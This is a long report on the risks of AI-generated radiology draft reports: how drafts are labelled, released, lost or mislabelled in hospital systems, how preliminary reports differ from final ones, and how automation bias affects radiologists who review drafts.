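| Message preview | "X-ray not yet reported" | "Preliminary report by trainee: open to read" | "Final report: open to read" |
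| Printing and export | Blocked | Status, name and time on every page | Status, name and time on every page |

### What survives copying and printing

Suppose the EHR shows unverified text on an amber background, with the status in a header above it. Overnight, a ward doctor copies the impression into the patient's notes as plain text, without the colour or header. The team on the morning round reads "lungs clear" and cannot tell that software wrote it.

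Colour and headers can fail in other ways. Amber doesn't show on a black-and-white printout, and some doctors can't distinguish the colours. A temporary doctor may come from a hospital where amber means urgent. The header scrolls out of sight in a long report, and a phone notification may show only the first few words of the findings. Colour and headers are still useful as extra cues, but the status has to be in the text.

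The report's status should appear at the top and again above the impression, the part doctors are most likely to copy. Someone who copies a single sentence would still omit the status, so the EHR could add the status and time to any text copied from an unverified report. Blocking copying would be less effective than it sounds, because a doctor can retype a sentence or read it to a colleague over the phone.

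If a warning inside the report is ordinary text, a radiologist may forget to delete it, and the final report will still carry the warning that no doctor has checked it. After seeing this a few times, ward staff would reasonably start to ignore the warning. The reporting system should therefore generate the line from the report's status, prevent anyone from editing it, and replace it at sign-off. The copy in the ward notes won't change, and shouldn't, because it records what the doctor read at 2:32.

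The time on a preliminary report matters as much as its status label. *Successful Claims Against EPs Involving Abnormal Findings After Patient Left ED* describes an emergency physician who discharged a patient after a verbal report that a head CT showed no acute changes. The radiologist's handwritten preliminary report described a 2 cm lesion near the pituitary gland but had no time on it, so nobody could establish when the physician could have seen it. The American College of Radiology asks hospitals to archive each preliminary report with the date and time they provided it and, where applicable, the name of the person or office that received it.

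### How often preliminary and final reports differ

Hospitals have long let wards act on trainees' reports before a senior radiologist reviews them. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 overnight CT and MRI scans that trainees in Nottingham reported over three weeks in 2022. Consultants changed 14.5% of the reports the next morning. The change could have altered treatment in 5.6% of cases, or about 2.7 patients a night, and 1.8% involved a major error. One trainee graded the severity of every change, so the boundaries between categories are rather uncertain.

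Most AI drafts are for X-rays, which have lower discrepancy rates. *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call* gives major discrepancy rates of 1.4% for X-rays, 2.4% for CT and 3.7% for MRI. At Washington University in St Louis, Mellnick and colleagues found discrepancies of any kind in 1.4% of more than 153,000 examinations, according to *Study finds low overall discrepancy rate between residents, attending radiologists* in Radiology Business. The most senior trainees had the highest rate, probably because their on-call duties were different.

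The lowest figure, 0.15%, comes from Toronto. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, asked emergency physicians to log the discrepancies they considered clinically significant, and they logged 28 among 18,185 examinations. The Nottingham rate for changes that could alter treatment is more than 30 times higher, but the Nottingham team checked every scan and included no X-rays. About two-thirds of the Toronto examinations were X-rays, and the count relied on busy doctors remembering to log discrepancies.

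The studies' results are more consistent on the type of error. In Nottingham, the trainee had not mentioned the finding in 45 of the 56 discrepancies that could have altered treatment, and in Toronto, 23 of the 28 were false negatives. So when a ward doctor acts on a wrong preliminary report, the report is usually too reassuring.

These rates don't apply to AI drafts, which may go wrong more or less often and in different ways. Huang and colleagues compare correcting an AI draft to a senior radiologist editing a trainee's report. The comparison fits the radiologist's task but not the ward doctor's, because a ward doctor who doubts a trainee's report can phone the trainee and ask what the image shows, but can't do the same with an AI draft.

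### When someone has acted on the earlier text

If the final report differs significantly from the preliminary one, the American College of Radiology asks the radiologist to report the change as soon as possible, in a way that reasonably ensures the treating doctor receives it. A phone call or an in-person conversation meets this standard, as does an electronic message if the system records that someone received and acknowledged it. The radiologist should then document the communication in the final report. Replacing the old text in the EHR would not be enough, because a doctor who has already read a result has little reason to open it again.

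Treating clinicians need to learn of revised diagnoses quickly because patients may leave before a correction arrives. In Toronto, the median time from the trainee's diagnosis to the revised one was 4.8 hours, and 19 of the 28 patients had left the emergency department by the time its physician learned of the change. All the patients could still be reached by phone. The hospital required radiologists to report trainees' errors by phone if the finding was critical, and by phone or electronically otherwise, but Friedman and colleagues found that staff had not followed the policy properly in several cases.

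The consequences can be serious even with a good recall system. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a Seoul hospital that recalled 759 discharged emergency patients over eight years because a senior radiologist had changed a trainee's CT or MRI report. Of the 686 who could be followed, 147 needed hospital admission and 41 had an adverse outcome, nearly always a delayed operation. None died in hospital within 30 days.

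For critical changes, the Seoul radiologists phone a liaison doctor on a dedicated line and enter the case in a system that automatically texts the doctors on call. Staff also phone every affected patient. Fixed roles matter because the doctor who ordered the scan may have gone home. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* recommends that the emergency department's medical director, or a deputy, review the previous day's tests. Washington University classifies each discrepancy by its severity and where the patient is. Diagnostic Imaging reports that under this scheme the radiology department can contact discharged patients itself if the result is not urgent.

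A consultant who corrects a trainee's overnight report can assume that the ward has seen it, but a radiologist reviewing an AI draft may not know that anyone outside the department has read it. If a hospital lets ward staff open AI drafts, the EHR has to log who opened each one and send that information to the reporting system before sign-off.

In the earlier example, a ward doctor stopped a pneumonia patient's antibiotics at 2:30 after reading an AI draft. When the radiologist opens the X-ray at 8:00, the screen should show that the ward doctor has read the draft. The radiologist finds the pneumonia, phones whoever is now responsible for the patient, and signs a report that includes a sentence such as "An AI draft visible from 02:10 described the lungs as clear; ward informed by phone at 08:14." The ward restarts the antibiotics because of the call, and a later investigator can understand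 from the report why the ward stopped them.

Software can't easily decide which changes need a call. Radiologists at Northwestern changed so many words in the average draft that an alert for every edit would go off almost constantly. The radiologist could instead indicate at sign-off whether the changes affect treatment, and would need to do so only if the log shows that someone has opened the draft.

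The American College of Radiology's communication parameter calls for archiving preliminary reports because doctors may have acted on them, but its AI guidance advises against permanently storing AI output that no qualified doctor has incorporated into a report. For a draft that never left radiology, the AI guidance conflicts mainly with the needs of audit. Once a ward doctor has opened the draft, the hospital should keep it, because the doctor may have acted on it just as they might on a trainee's report.

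### The dispute over access outside radiology

Supporters of wider access to AI drafts argue that emergency doctors often can't wait for a radiologist, so they act on their own reading of the X-ray. Without a draft, a doctor working at 2 a.m. has only that non-specialist reading. A draft might include a finding the doctor would have missed.

The evidence of delay is good. Besides the Toronto figures, the median gap between the preliminary and final reports in the Seoul recalls was about nine hours, and patients with a longer gap were more likely to need admission. However, a trainee had already read the scans in these hospitals, so the argument is stronger for a hospital with nobody in radiology overnight. The other premise, that drafts would improve emergency doctors' decisions, is largely untested. There appears to be no published trial in which emergency staff acted on unread AI drafts,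 and in the drafting trials described earlier, a radiologist always checked the text first.

Opponents argue that a draft gives a conclusion to someone who may be unable to check it, and that a fluent "no abnormality" discourages a second look. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* finds that fully automated models are still prone to occasional inaccuracies and omissions, and concludes that a radiologist must review their reports before clinical use. The American College of Radiology recommends against communicating AI output before a qualified user has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. A qualified user is a licensed physician who could do the same work without the AI. An experienced emergency doctor might meet this definition for a simple wrist X-ray, but probably not for an abdominal CT. Hartford HealthCare's idea of offering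 drafts to clinicians already comfortable with X-rays may therefore be closer to the guidance than it first appears. The guidance is not legally binding.

Both opponents and supporters of early access can cite the Nottingham study. It found errors that could have altered treatment in 5.6% of reports, but Dean and colleagues' follow-up found no documented harm to these patients after two years. However, consultants reviewed those scans the next morning, and the hospital had a process for alerting the clinical teams. Hospitals that release AI drafts because they are short of radiologists have the best case for early access, but they will probably also be slow to correct the drafts, so they are often the least able to make early access safe.

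On the current evidence, hospitals should keep the full text of an AI draft report inside radiology until a doctor has read the images. They can reduce the delay in several ways without releasing the draft early.

The simplest option is an alert without the report text, such as "Software has flagged this X-ray for urgent review. No report yet. Call radiology." In Northwestern's silent test for pneumothorax, the software would have produced about one such alert a day across the health system, and roughly two in three would have been false alarms by the study's criteria. At that volume, false alarms do little harm, because each one only makes a doctor look at an image sooner. The greater danger is that staff come to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, when the software missed more than a quarter of the true cases.

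The emergency doctor can also phone a radiologist, who opens the images and the draft together and gives a verbal preliminary report. The communication parameter already allows verbal reports if someone documents them. The call takes a few minutes of the radiologist's time and gives the ward a human reading of the images.

A hospital can also pay for more radiologists. When the Toronto hospital began keeping senior radiologists on site outside normal hours, the share of CT reports that met its turnaround targets rose from 17% to 76% during the day and from 55% to 89% overnight. This costs far more than turning on a software feature, but it shortens the wait for a verified report.

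A hospital that still wants to release drafts could limit them to X-rays and to emergency doctors trained to read X-rays, and make the drafts available on randomly chosen nights. It could then measure how quickly patients got the right treatment, how many got the wrong treatment and how many it had to recall, which would be more useful to both sides than another study of drafting speed.

### Release to patients

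US patients can often read a final radiology report online before their own doctor has seen it. Federal information blocking rules prohibit healthcare providers from unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2021), guidance from the federal health IT office, explains that draft notes and unconfirmed test results may not be appropriate to release until they are final. But if someone uses them to make decisions about a patient, they become part of the record the rules cover. The American College of Radiology's *Information Blocking FAQ* applies the same test to unsigned radiology reports, which the rules generally exclude unless someone is using them to make decisions about the patient.

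This guidance was not written for AI drafts, but its logic is fairly easy to apply to them. The rules probably don't cover a draft that only the radiologist sees, and then corrects and signs, but they probably do cover one that leads a ward doctor to stop antibiotics. The patient can ask for that draft. A hospital that releases drafts to its wards therefore can't safely treat them as private working papers.

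The rules don't require a hospital to publish such a draft on its portal unprompted. A second page of ONC's *FAQ Topics* explains that the duty is to respond promptly once someone asks. A hospital can reasonably keep unread text off the portal because the report isn't finished, but delaying finished reports is riskier. According to the American College of Radiology's *Information Blocking Overview Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a general policy of holding results for clinicians to review first would probably count as interference, though interference is not automatically a violation. Honouring a patient's documented request to wait probably would not count as interference.

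Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* describes laws in Texas and Kentucky that require radiology reports likely to show cancer to be held for about three days after they become final. If AI software sent a draft with a final status code, the three days would start before a radiologist had read the scan, and an automatic system could release the unreviewed draft when they ended. In most other states, the same error could put the draft on the patient portal immediately.

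Enforcement is still limited. Reed Smith counts more than 2,500 complaints by July 2026 and no provider publicly penalised. A federal rule in October 2026 left the existing rules unchanged, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. A separate privacy rule will cut the basic deadline for giving patients copies of their records from 30 days to 15. Most of its requirements apply from July 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Changes To Speed Patient Access, Support Coordinated Care* (2026).

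The three Chinese hospitals in the Janus-Pro-CXR trial used a simpler process. According to Bai and colleagues, a senior doctor signs each report before it reaches the hospital's main system, and patients then read it in an app, at a terminal or on paper. A US hospital can do much the same, but it also needs a way to retrieve any draft that influenced care. If a patient asks for a draft, the hospital should provide it together with its original warning and the final report, so the patient doesn't mistake the software's text for the diagnosis.

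## How drafts disappear from view

An AI draft is lost if the radiologist who should review it can't find it, and unlabelled if someone can read the text without learning that it is a draft.

A lost draft is most serious when the examination also disappears from the worklist, because then nobody reads the images. An unlabelled draft can do harm as soon as a doctor acts on it. AI software can cause both problems by sending its draft with a final status, which removes the examination from the worklist and makes the draft look like a finished report to ward staff using the EHR.

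### Seven causes

The draft and the order may carry different accession numbers. Suppose the RIS issues the number 0048213, and the AI server stores it as a numeric value instead of text, which removes the leading zeros. The server returns a draft for examination 48213. The reporting system has no such examination, so it discards the draft or puts it in an error list. It is worse if the shortened number matches another patient's examination, which can happen when two hospitals have merged and their numbers overlap. The reporting system should therefore also check the patient's identifier before it files a draft.

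A filter can hide an examination at the moment its draft arrives. Radiologists often filter their worklists by status, and many of those filters will be older than the AI software. If the hospital adds a status called "AI draft ready", a filter that selects only "unread" will leave out any examination with that status, and the list will get shorter just as it would if a radiologist had read the examination.

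The RIS may also remove the examination from the unread list itself, because it treats the arrival of any report text as a reading. Changing the filters would not help much, since the RIS now wrongly records the examination as read. Sending a draft with the wrong status code can cause this error.

An examination can be on a list that nobody reads, while the worklists that people do read look clear. Some systems could assign each draft to the radiologist named on the order, who may be on leave or may have left the hospital. Others could assign it to a service account that no person uses.

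A draft may reach the right screen and still go unseen because the panel that holds it is closed. At a hospital trust in Newcastle, every staff member whom inspectors asked for a tour of the electronic systems admitted there were sections they had never opened, according to UKAuthority's *Regulator criticises use of digital systems at Newcastle Hospitals trust*. A draft can also be too long for its field. If the field holds 2,000 characters and the draft has 2,300, the reader loses the end, where the impression usually is. The cut is harder to spot after a full stop than in the middle of a word, because the remaining text looks like a complete report.

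Interface software typically copies only the fields it is configured to copy, so it can deliver the text intact but drop the label. The AIAST label could be lost this way, as could a warning line that the software mistakes for a title. The ward doctor has no way to notice, because nothing appears to be missing.

During an outage, a missing draft can be mistaken for a sign that the software found nothing. Northwestern's pneumothorax software flagged only about one X-ray a day. If flags arrive at random at that rate, more than a third of days will have none even when the software is working. Staff who watched only for flags would need about three days in a row without one before they had good reason to suspect a fault. But the software analysed more than 50 X-rays an hour on average, so staff could detect the same fault within an hour by counting analyses.

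| Cause | What people see | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accession mismatch | The AI server's log lists a draft, but the report field is blank | Send one examination whose number starts with zeros and another whose number changes after imaging |
| Filter omits the status | The worklist gets shorter as drafts arrive | List all unfinished examinations, remove those on a worklist that someone is reading, and check that none remain |
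| Status change | The unread count falls, but no radiologist has signed | Search for examinations that the RIS counts as read and no person has signed |
| Absent user or unowned queue | One list grows while the others look clear | Assign a test draft to a closed account and see who gets an alert |
| Hidden panel or truncated field | The report looks blank, or shorter than it should be | Send a very long draft that ends in a marker word, and look for the word from an ordinary user's account |
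| Stripped label | The text reads like a doctor's report | Send a labelled draft and check the EHR screen, the printout and the phone notification |
| Outage | No drafts or alerts, as on a quiet day | Disconnect the AI server on a test system and check that the worklist shows a failure |

### Precedents without AI

Hospitals have lost orders, letters and images in similar ways for years. The incidents below did not involve AI drafts, but they show how such faults start and how long they can last. They do not show how often an AI draft would go missing.

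In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new EHR from Cerner (later bought by Oracle). Doctors placing an order had to choose a location from a drop-down list that included places the software could not match to that type of order. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), by the VA Office of Inspector General, reports that when a doctor picked one of these places, the EHR accepted the order, gave no warning, and sent it to a holding list called the unknown queue. The intended department never received the order, and hospital staff could not see the queue.

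By June 2021, the EHR had misdirected more than 11,000 orders, 8,531 of them for radiology. The VA's deputy secretary objected that the radiology orders should not count because they were not really unfilled. The inspectors kept them in the total because radiology staff had to deal with every one. Without them, the total would still be 2,512.

Clinical reviewers assessed 1,286 orders and found 149 cases of harm, two of which they classed as major. In one of these, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a follow-up appointment, later called a crisis line with a plan to harm themselves, and was hospitalized. The three cases that the VA Office of Inspector General describes in detail all involve missed appointments, so the extent of harm from lost radiology orders is less clear.

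A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the switch, because patients were asking about examinations that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's service desk investigated the next day and found more than 2,000 lost orders. The queue still held orders after Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. In June 2022, the official in charge of the EHR programme told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had found 522 in it that morning.

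The Newcastle case is closer to an AI draft, because the lost documents were waiting for a second person's signature. After one member of staff drafted a letter, another clinician had to sign it off before it went out, according to The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters*. If that step went wrong, the letter stayed in a consultant's document folder. In September 2023, Newcastle Hospitals began reviewing 24,000 documents, some of them five years old, that might not have reached patients' general practitioners (GPs). These included discharge summaries and clinic letters, but also internal documents, so the number of lost letters must be lower than the 24,000 in the headlines. The trust promised to contact patients and GPs if it found any concerns, but its statement came too early to count any harm.

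Pulse's *Hospital trust fails to send 24,000 electronic patient documents to GPs* reports that staff had complained to the national regulator about delayed letters. A check then showed that most consultants had unsent letters in their accounts, according to Computing's *24,000 letters to patients lost by NHS hospital*. Apparently nobody was counting the unsent letters across all accounts.

The trust said the documents made up less than 0.3% of its patient contacts. Smith and Evans (2024), in *Clinical correspondence failures between point of care*, a presentation to the regional health board, estimate that 99.9% of the 15 million items sent to local GPs each year arrive, which would still leave 15,000 failures. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from a single GP surgery. They also explain that losses go unnoticed because GPs often aren't expecting a document by a particular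 time, so they don't worry when it fails to arrive. Radiologists who get AI drafts for only some examinations are in the same position.

The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), has also found large numbers of images that nobody qualified had read. At worst, a lost draft can have the same result. *The Chief Inspector of Hospitals has used CQC's urgent enforcement powers* (CQC, 2016) describes an inspection at Worcestershire Acute Hospitals, prompted by concerns about long waits for X-ray reports and the trust's handling of its backlog. The trust later confirmed that 25,622 X-ray images had gone unreported since 2013, according to National Health Executive's *CQC orders trust to clear radiology backlog over patient harm fears*. A member of the public had raised the alarm.

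At Portsmouth, the Care Quality Commission found 23,000 chest X-rays from the previous 12 months that had no formal review by a radiologist or another suitably trained clinician. The cause was a decision by the radiology department rather than a software fault. According to HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, the department had agreed not to review most chest X-rays, and junior doctors missed fatal lung cancers.

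HSJ also describes a wider practice called auto-reporting, in which radiology departments close some examinations without reading them and leave the images to the doctors who ordered them. Nicola Strickland, then president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said hospitals generally did not count these examinations as backlog, and it was difficult to trace the ones no radiologist had reviewed. This is the nearest precedent for an AI draft that takes an examination off the unread list, because in both cases the department's figures improve even though no radiologist has read the images.

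Patients, staff and a member of the public raised the first concerns in Spokane, Newcastle and Worcestershire. Hospitals should not rely on people to report problems in this way. UKAuthority reports that inspectors at Newcastle also found a culture in which staff could not raise concerns openly. Patients would be even less likely to notice a missing AI draft, because they may ask about a late X-ray result but few would know that a draft was supposed to exist.

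### A daily count

A hospital can detect a lost draft without knowing the cause if it accounts for every examination. The following figures are invented. On Monday, a hospital completes 1,000 X-rays of the types its drafting software covers. At midnight, its records show:

| Outcome | Examinations |
|---|---|
| A radiologist signed a report that started from the draft | 905 |
| A radiologist rejected the draft | 40 |
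| The draft is waiting for review | 30 |
| The software failed and recorded a reason | 15 |
| **No record of any outcome** | **10** |

The known outcomes add up to 990, so ten examinations are unaccounted for. At that rate, the hospital would lose track of 3,650 examinations a year, even with 99% of outcomes known. Some of the ten may have a harmless explanation. For example, a radiologist may have signed a dictated report before the draft arrived, and the log may have no category for that. Someone still has to look up all ten accession numbers and check first whether a radiologist has read the images.

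The figure of 1,000 must come from the RIS or the PACS, because the AI server can't count X-rays it never received. The hospital should compare the two lists examination by examination instead of relying on the totals. If a repeated message makes the log count one draft twice, the total can look right even though an examination is missing. The hospital should check the 40 rejected drafts and 15 failures separately, since those patients still need a report.

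Suppose that, of the 30 drafts waiting for review, 29 have waited 20 minutes and one has waited 20 hours. The average wait is 59 minutes, which sounds acceptable, but it would be the same if all 30 had waited 59 minutes and none had been forgotten. The age of the oldest draft distinguishes these cases. It is also a good clue to a fault, because radiologists usually read a very old examination if they can see it, so one that is far older than the rest is probably not on anybody's list.

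An average calculated from signed reports would be even less useful, because it leaves out examinations that nobody reads. Waiting time should be measured from when the radiographer completes the examination, since an examination with no draft has no draft arrival time. The hospital also has to keep tracking Monday's 1,000 examinations until all of them have a signed report. If it switches to counting only Tuesday's X-rays on Tuesday, the patient who has waited 20 hours drops out of the figures as well.

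### Owners and alarms

Every queue needs an owner on every shift, including the error lists that nobody expects to use. The owner should be a role, such as the duty radiologist, because a named person will eventually go on leave. When the hospital closes someone's account, the system should return that person's drafts to the shared list.

Error lists are needed because an order that the software can't deliver has to go somewhere. The VA's deputy secretary reported that local leaders firmly opposed eliminating one such list, the unknown queue. But a leader at the Spokane hospital estimated that staff spent 165 hours monitoring it in about six months.

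Stopping the fault at its source is better. The VA's older EHR warned the doctor about an invalid order and would not accept a signature on it. A reporting system could similarly reject a draft whose accession number matches nothing and send an error back to the AI server, so that the worklist would show a failure. The error list would then hold only the cases that the software could not return.

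How long a draft should wait before it triggers an alarm depends on where the patient is. Among 30 English hospital trusts, the Care Quality Commission found reporting targets that ranged from an hour to two working days for emergency department examinations and from five to 21 days for outpatient examinations. A single 24-hour alarm would come far too late for most emergency patients and would go off constantly for outpatients. Each alarm should go first to the queue's owner. If nobody responds, it should go to someone who doesn't work from that queue, because an absent owner is one of the problems the alarm has to catch.

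The trusts that monitored themselves effectively had triggers that warned them when a backlog was forming. However, the Care Quality Commission's *Radiology review* (2018) notes that even trusts that monitored their performance did not always report on time, and that the average vacancy rate was 14%. If a warning reveals a shortage of radiologists, the trust still has to find more of them.

Smith and Evans recommend that systems confirm delivery, much as messaging apps mark a message as read. The confirmation has to come from the receiving system. In Spokane, the EHR showed doctors' orders as delivered when they had not reached the intended department. For an AI draft, the reporting system should confirm that it has filed the text under the right examination, and a separate entry should show when a radiologist opened it. Hospitals can't count on inspectors to check for this. HSIB, which investigated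 patient safety incidents in England, found that inspections did not look at whether hospitals had a monitored system for acknowledging important radiology findings.

### Test cases through the whole path

Testing each program separately can miss most of the faults in the first table, because they arise where one program passes data to another. The hospital should send X-rays of an invented patient through the whole route, from the imaging machine to the radiologist's screen and the EHR. Sending one ordinary case a day would confirm that drafts are arriving. Staff should run the full set of tests, including the cases that ought to fail, after every software update and any change to worklist filters or status codes.

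An automatic test can check that the text, the number and the status are correct, but it can't easily confirm that a tired radiologist would see the panel, so a person should also look at the screen. That person should use an ordinary account, because an administrator with full access may see a draft that the people who need it can't. In Spokane, only radiology staff with a particular level of access could find the unprocessed radiology orders in a "virtual room".

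Test patients create a small risk, because a test X-ray that arrives could hide a missing real one in the daily count. The count must leave test patients out, and their names should be impossible to mistake for real ones.

### When the software is down

The worklist needs to show when AI drafting is down so that radiologists don't have to guess. The AI server can send a short signal every minute, and if the signals stop, the worklist can display a banner such as "AI drafting offline since 02:10. Read all examinations as usual." A server can keep sending signals while its model is stuck, so the banner should also appear when X-rays arrive but no drafts come back.

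During an outage, the worklist should stop using AI priorities. If it sorts by AI urgency score, examinations without a score may end up at the bottom of the list, and the patients who arrived during the outage would wait longest. Sorting by the urgency on the order and the time waited avoids this. Radiologists should dictate from the ordinary template without waiting for drafts.

AI drafts saved radiologists at Northwestern about 29 seconds per examination. At that rate, reading 1,000 X-rays without drafts would take roughly eight extra hours. A hospital that has reduced its staffing because of AI drafts should decide in advance who would do that extra work.

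When the server comes back, it should skip examinations that already have a signed report and draft the most urgent unread ones first. A member of staff should then check that every X-ray from the outage has a report or is on someone's worklist. If the software also returns lists of findings, the entries for those hours should read "not analysed", so that a doctor who opens one next month doesn't mistake an empty list for a normal X-ray.

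## Whether radiologists check the drafts they sign

A radiologist may not fully check a draft even when it appears on the right screen with the right label. For example, a chest X-ray might show a small tumour at the top of the left lung. The AI draft states that the heart is normal in size, the lung bases are clear and there is no fluid around the lungs. The radiologist compares each sentence with the image, finds that all three are true, and signs the report without adding the tumour.

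### Why a labelled draft can still mislead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have found it wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with dividing it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgement for a wrong automated cue, as when a radiologist keeps a draft's sentence about a nodule that is really a blood vessel. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as with the tumour above. The radiologist can compare a false sentence with the image, but a draft that leaves out the tumour gives no reason to look at the top of the lung.

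Omissions are common in both AI drafts and radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers found a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* counted 117 errors in 800 consecutive emergency reports, and omission was the most common type. A draft that omits a finding can therefore look much like a competent radiologist's report.

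A draft can also anchor the radiologist, who then sticks to a first diagnosis despite conflicting evidence. *Why we still miss breast cancers* traces anchoring in mammography largely to overreliance on previous reports. In its example, a radiologist read a woman's breast calcifications as benign in 2015. Five years later, a different radiologist called them suspicious, and a biopsy found an early form of cancer. An AI draft could anchor a radiologist more strongly than an old report because it describes the current image.

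Good drafts can also be hard to check because their errors are rare. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) reports that reviewers found no error in 97.4% of the sentences written by one Microsoft model, compared with 97.7% in the original reports. A radiologist would have to check about 38 of the model's sentences to find one with an error. People searching images tend to miss targets that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that computer-aided detection reduces this effect when the software is accurate, but that people miss more cancers when it is wrong.

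Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, as Rohan Khera of Yale and his co-authors argue in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. If a department raises its daily targets to match the faster reporting, radiologists lose the time they might have used to look again.

### Reader studies of AI drafts

In an early pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta, Dogra and colleagues gave 20 chest CT scans to one qualified radiologist and two trainees. Each reader reported half the scans from a normal template and half from an imitation AI draft. To make the drafts, the team had the language model GPT-4 insert findings from the original reports into the template and, for half the scans, add one to three errors. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with drafts. An independent radiologist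 counted an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with a draft and 0.38 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Those averages amount to about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, too few for the pilot to settle much. Acosta and colleagues also do not report the most useful number, which is how many of the planted errors survived, or whether readers caught false findings more often than omissions. Their software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was true, which would draw attention to an invented nodule but not to a missing one. Four of the team had co-founded a2z Radiology AI or worked for it part-time.

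Later studies used real models. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a study by Eun Kyoung Hong, the radiologist who warned that such models can invent findings. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. During the study, their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays but 52.6% for X-rays that showed disease.

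Applied Radiology suggests that the rise in acceptance reflects growing trust. If the model and the mix of X-rays stayed the same, the change must have come from the radiologists rather than from better drafts. They may have sensibly stopped rewording sentences that were already correct, or they may have checked the drafts less, and either would raise the acceptance rate.

Drafts can also help radiologists find abnormalities. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* summarises a reader study in which AI drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised detection of a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) from 84.3% to 90.8% of cases. The corresponding author worked for the model's developer. A safeguard that led radiologists to ignore drafts would lose this benefit.

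Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked readers' eyes as they wrote reports in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, which the journal *Radiology* published in 2026. Eight trainees and medical students in Aachen each read the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times, first typing free text, then filling in a structured template, and finally editing a template that AI had filled in. Their agreement with an expert panel, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the plain template and 0.71 with the AI template.

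The AI scored 0.81 on its own, so the readers must have overridden some correct suggestions, which is the opposite of automation bias. The team had told the readers that the AI was a "work in progress", and six of the eight reported low trust in it. If a hospital tells its radiologists that its software is thoroughly tested, they might make fewer needless corrections but miss more errors.

The eye tracking is harder to interpret. The four least experienced readers looked at each X-ray for an average of 28.4 seconds with free text, 16.5 with the plain template and 8.8 with the AI template. The more experienced readers' times hardly changed. The difference between the two templates was not statistically significant, but with so few readers the study could easily have missed a real effect. The plain template was also a draft of sorts, because it started with every finding set to "none" or "normal",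 and readers could accept those answers.

With both templates, readers looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. Neither template had fields for these areas, or for a pneumothorax or a bone injury. Khoobi and colleagues scored accuracy only on the listed findings, so missing the tumour in the opening example would not have lowered a reader's score.

Some software suggests text as the radiologist types. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists reported 50 chest X-rays with and without suggestions that they could accept with the Tab key. They accepted 59% of suggestions overall, with individual rates ranging from 41% to 68%. Average writing time was 7.8% lower with suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The radiologist who accepted the fewest suggestions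 took slightly longer with them than without.

Software compared these reports with the original reports, but nobody checked them against the images. With AI, the wording was slightly closer to the originals, while the score for the main findings fell from 0.40 to 0.37, a difference that could be chance. Closer wording does not indicate a more accurate report, because a model trained on such reports tends to reproduce their phrasing. Each suggestion also depends on the text already written, so if a radiologist accepts a wrong sentence early on, the next suggestion may well be consistent with it.

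### What happens when the software is wrong

No published radiology study appears to have planted errors in drafts and then separately counted the false findings and omissions that radiologists left uncorrected. The closest evidence comes from mammography, where the software gives a rating or a mark instead of a written draft.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

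Taib, Chen and colleagues tested how readers responded to a commercial product's real mistakes, separating missed cancers from false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, the absence of a mark reassured the readers, and their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They could dismiss false marks, and on the 14 cases where the software had marked something harmless, the share of women they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

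The readers fixated slightly less often on the cancers that the software had missed, at 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That drop looks too small to explain the cancers they missed, so they may have looked at some of them and decided they were harmless. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concludes that the risk of missing a cancer may be highest when the AI result is clean.

If drafts affect radiologists the way marks do, omissions are the greater danger. Drafts could be worse than marks in this respect, because a sentence such as "no suspicious mass" is more reassuring than an unmarked image. False findings may also survive more often in a draft, because a fluent description can be more convincing than a coloured outline. These experiments contained far more AI errors than a good product would make, and the readers knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. The results show that wrong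 output can change experienced radiologists' judgements, but not how often this happens in clinical practice.
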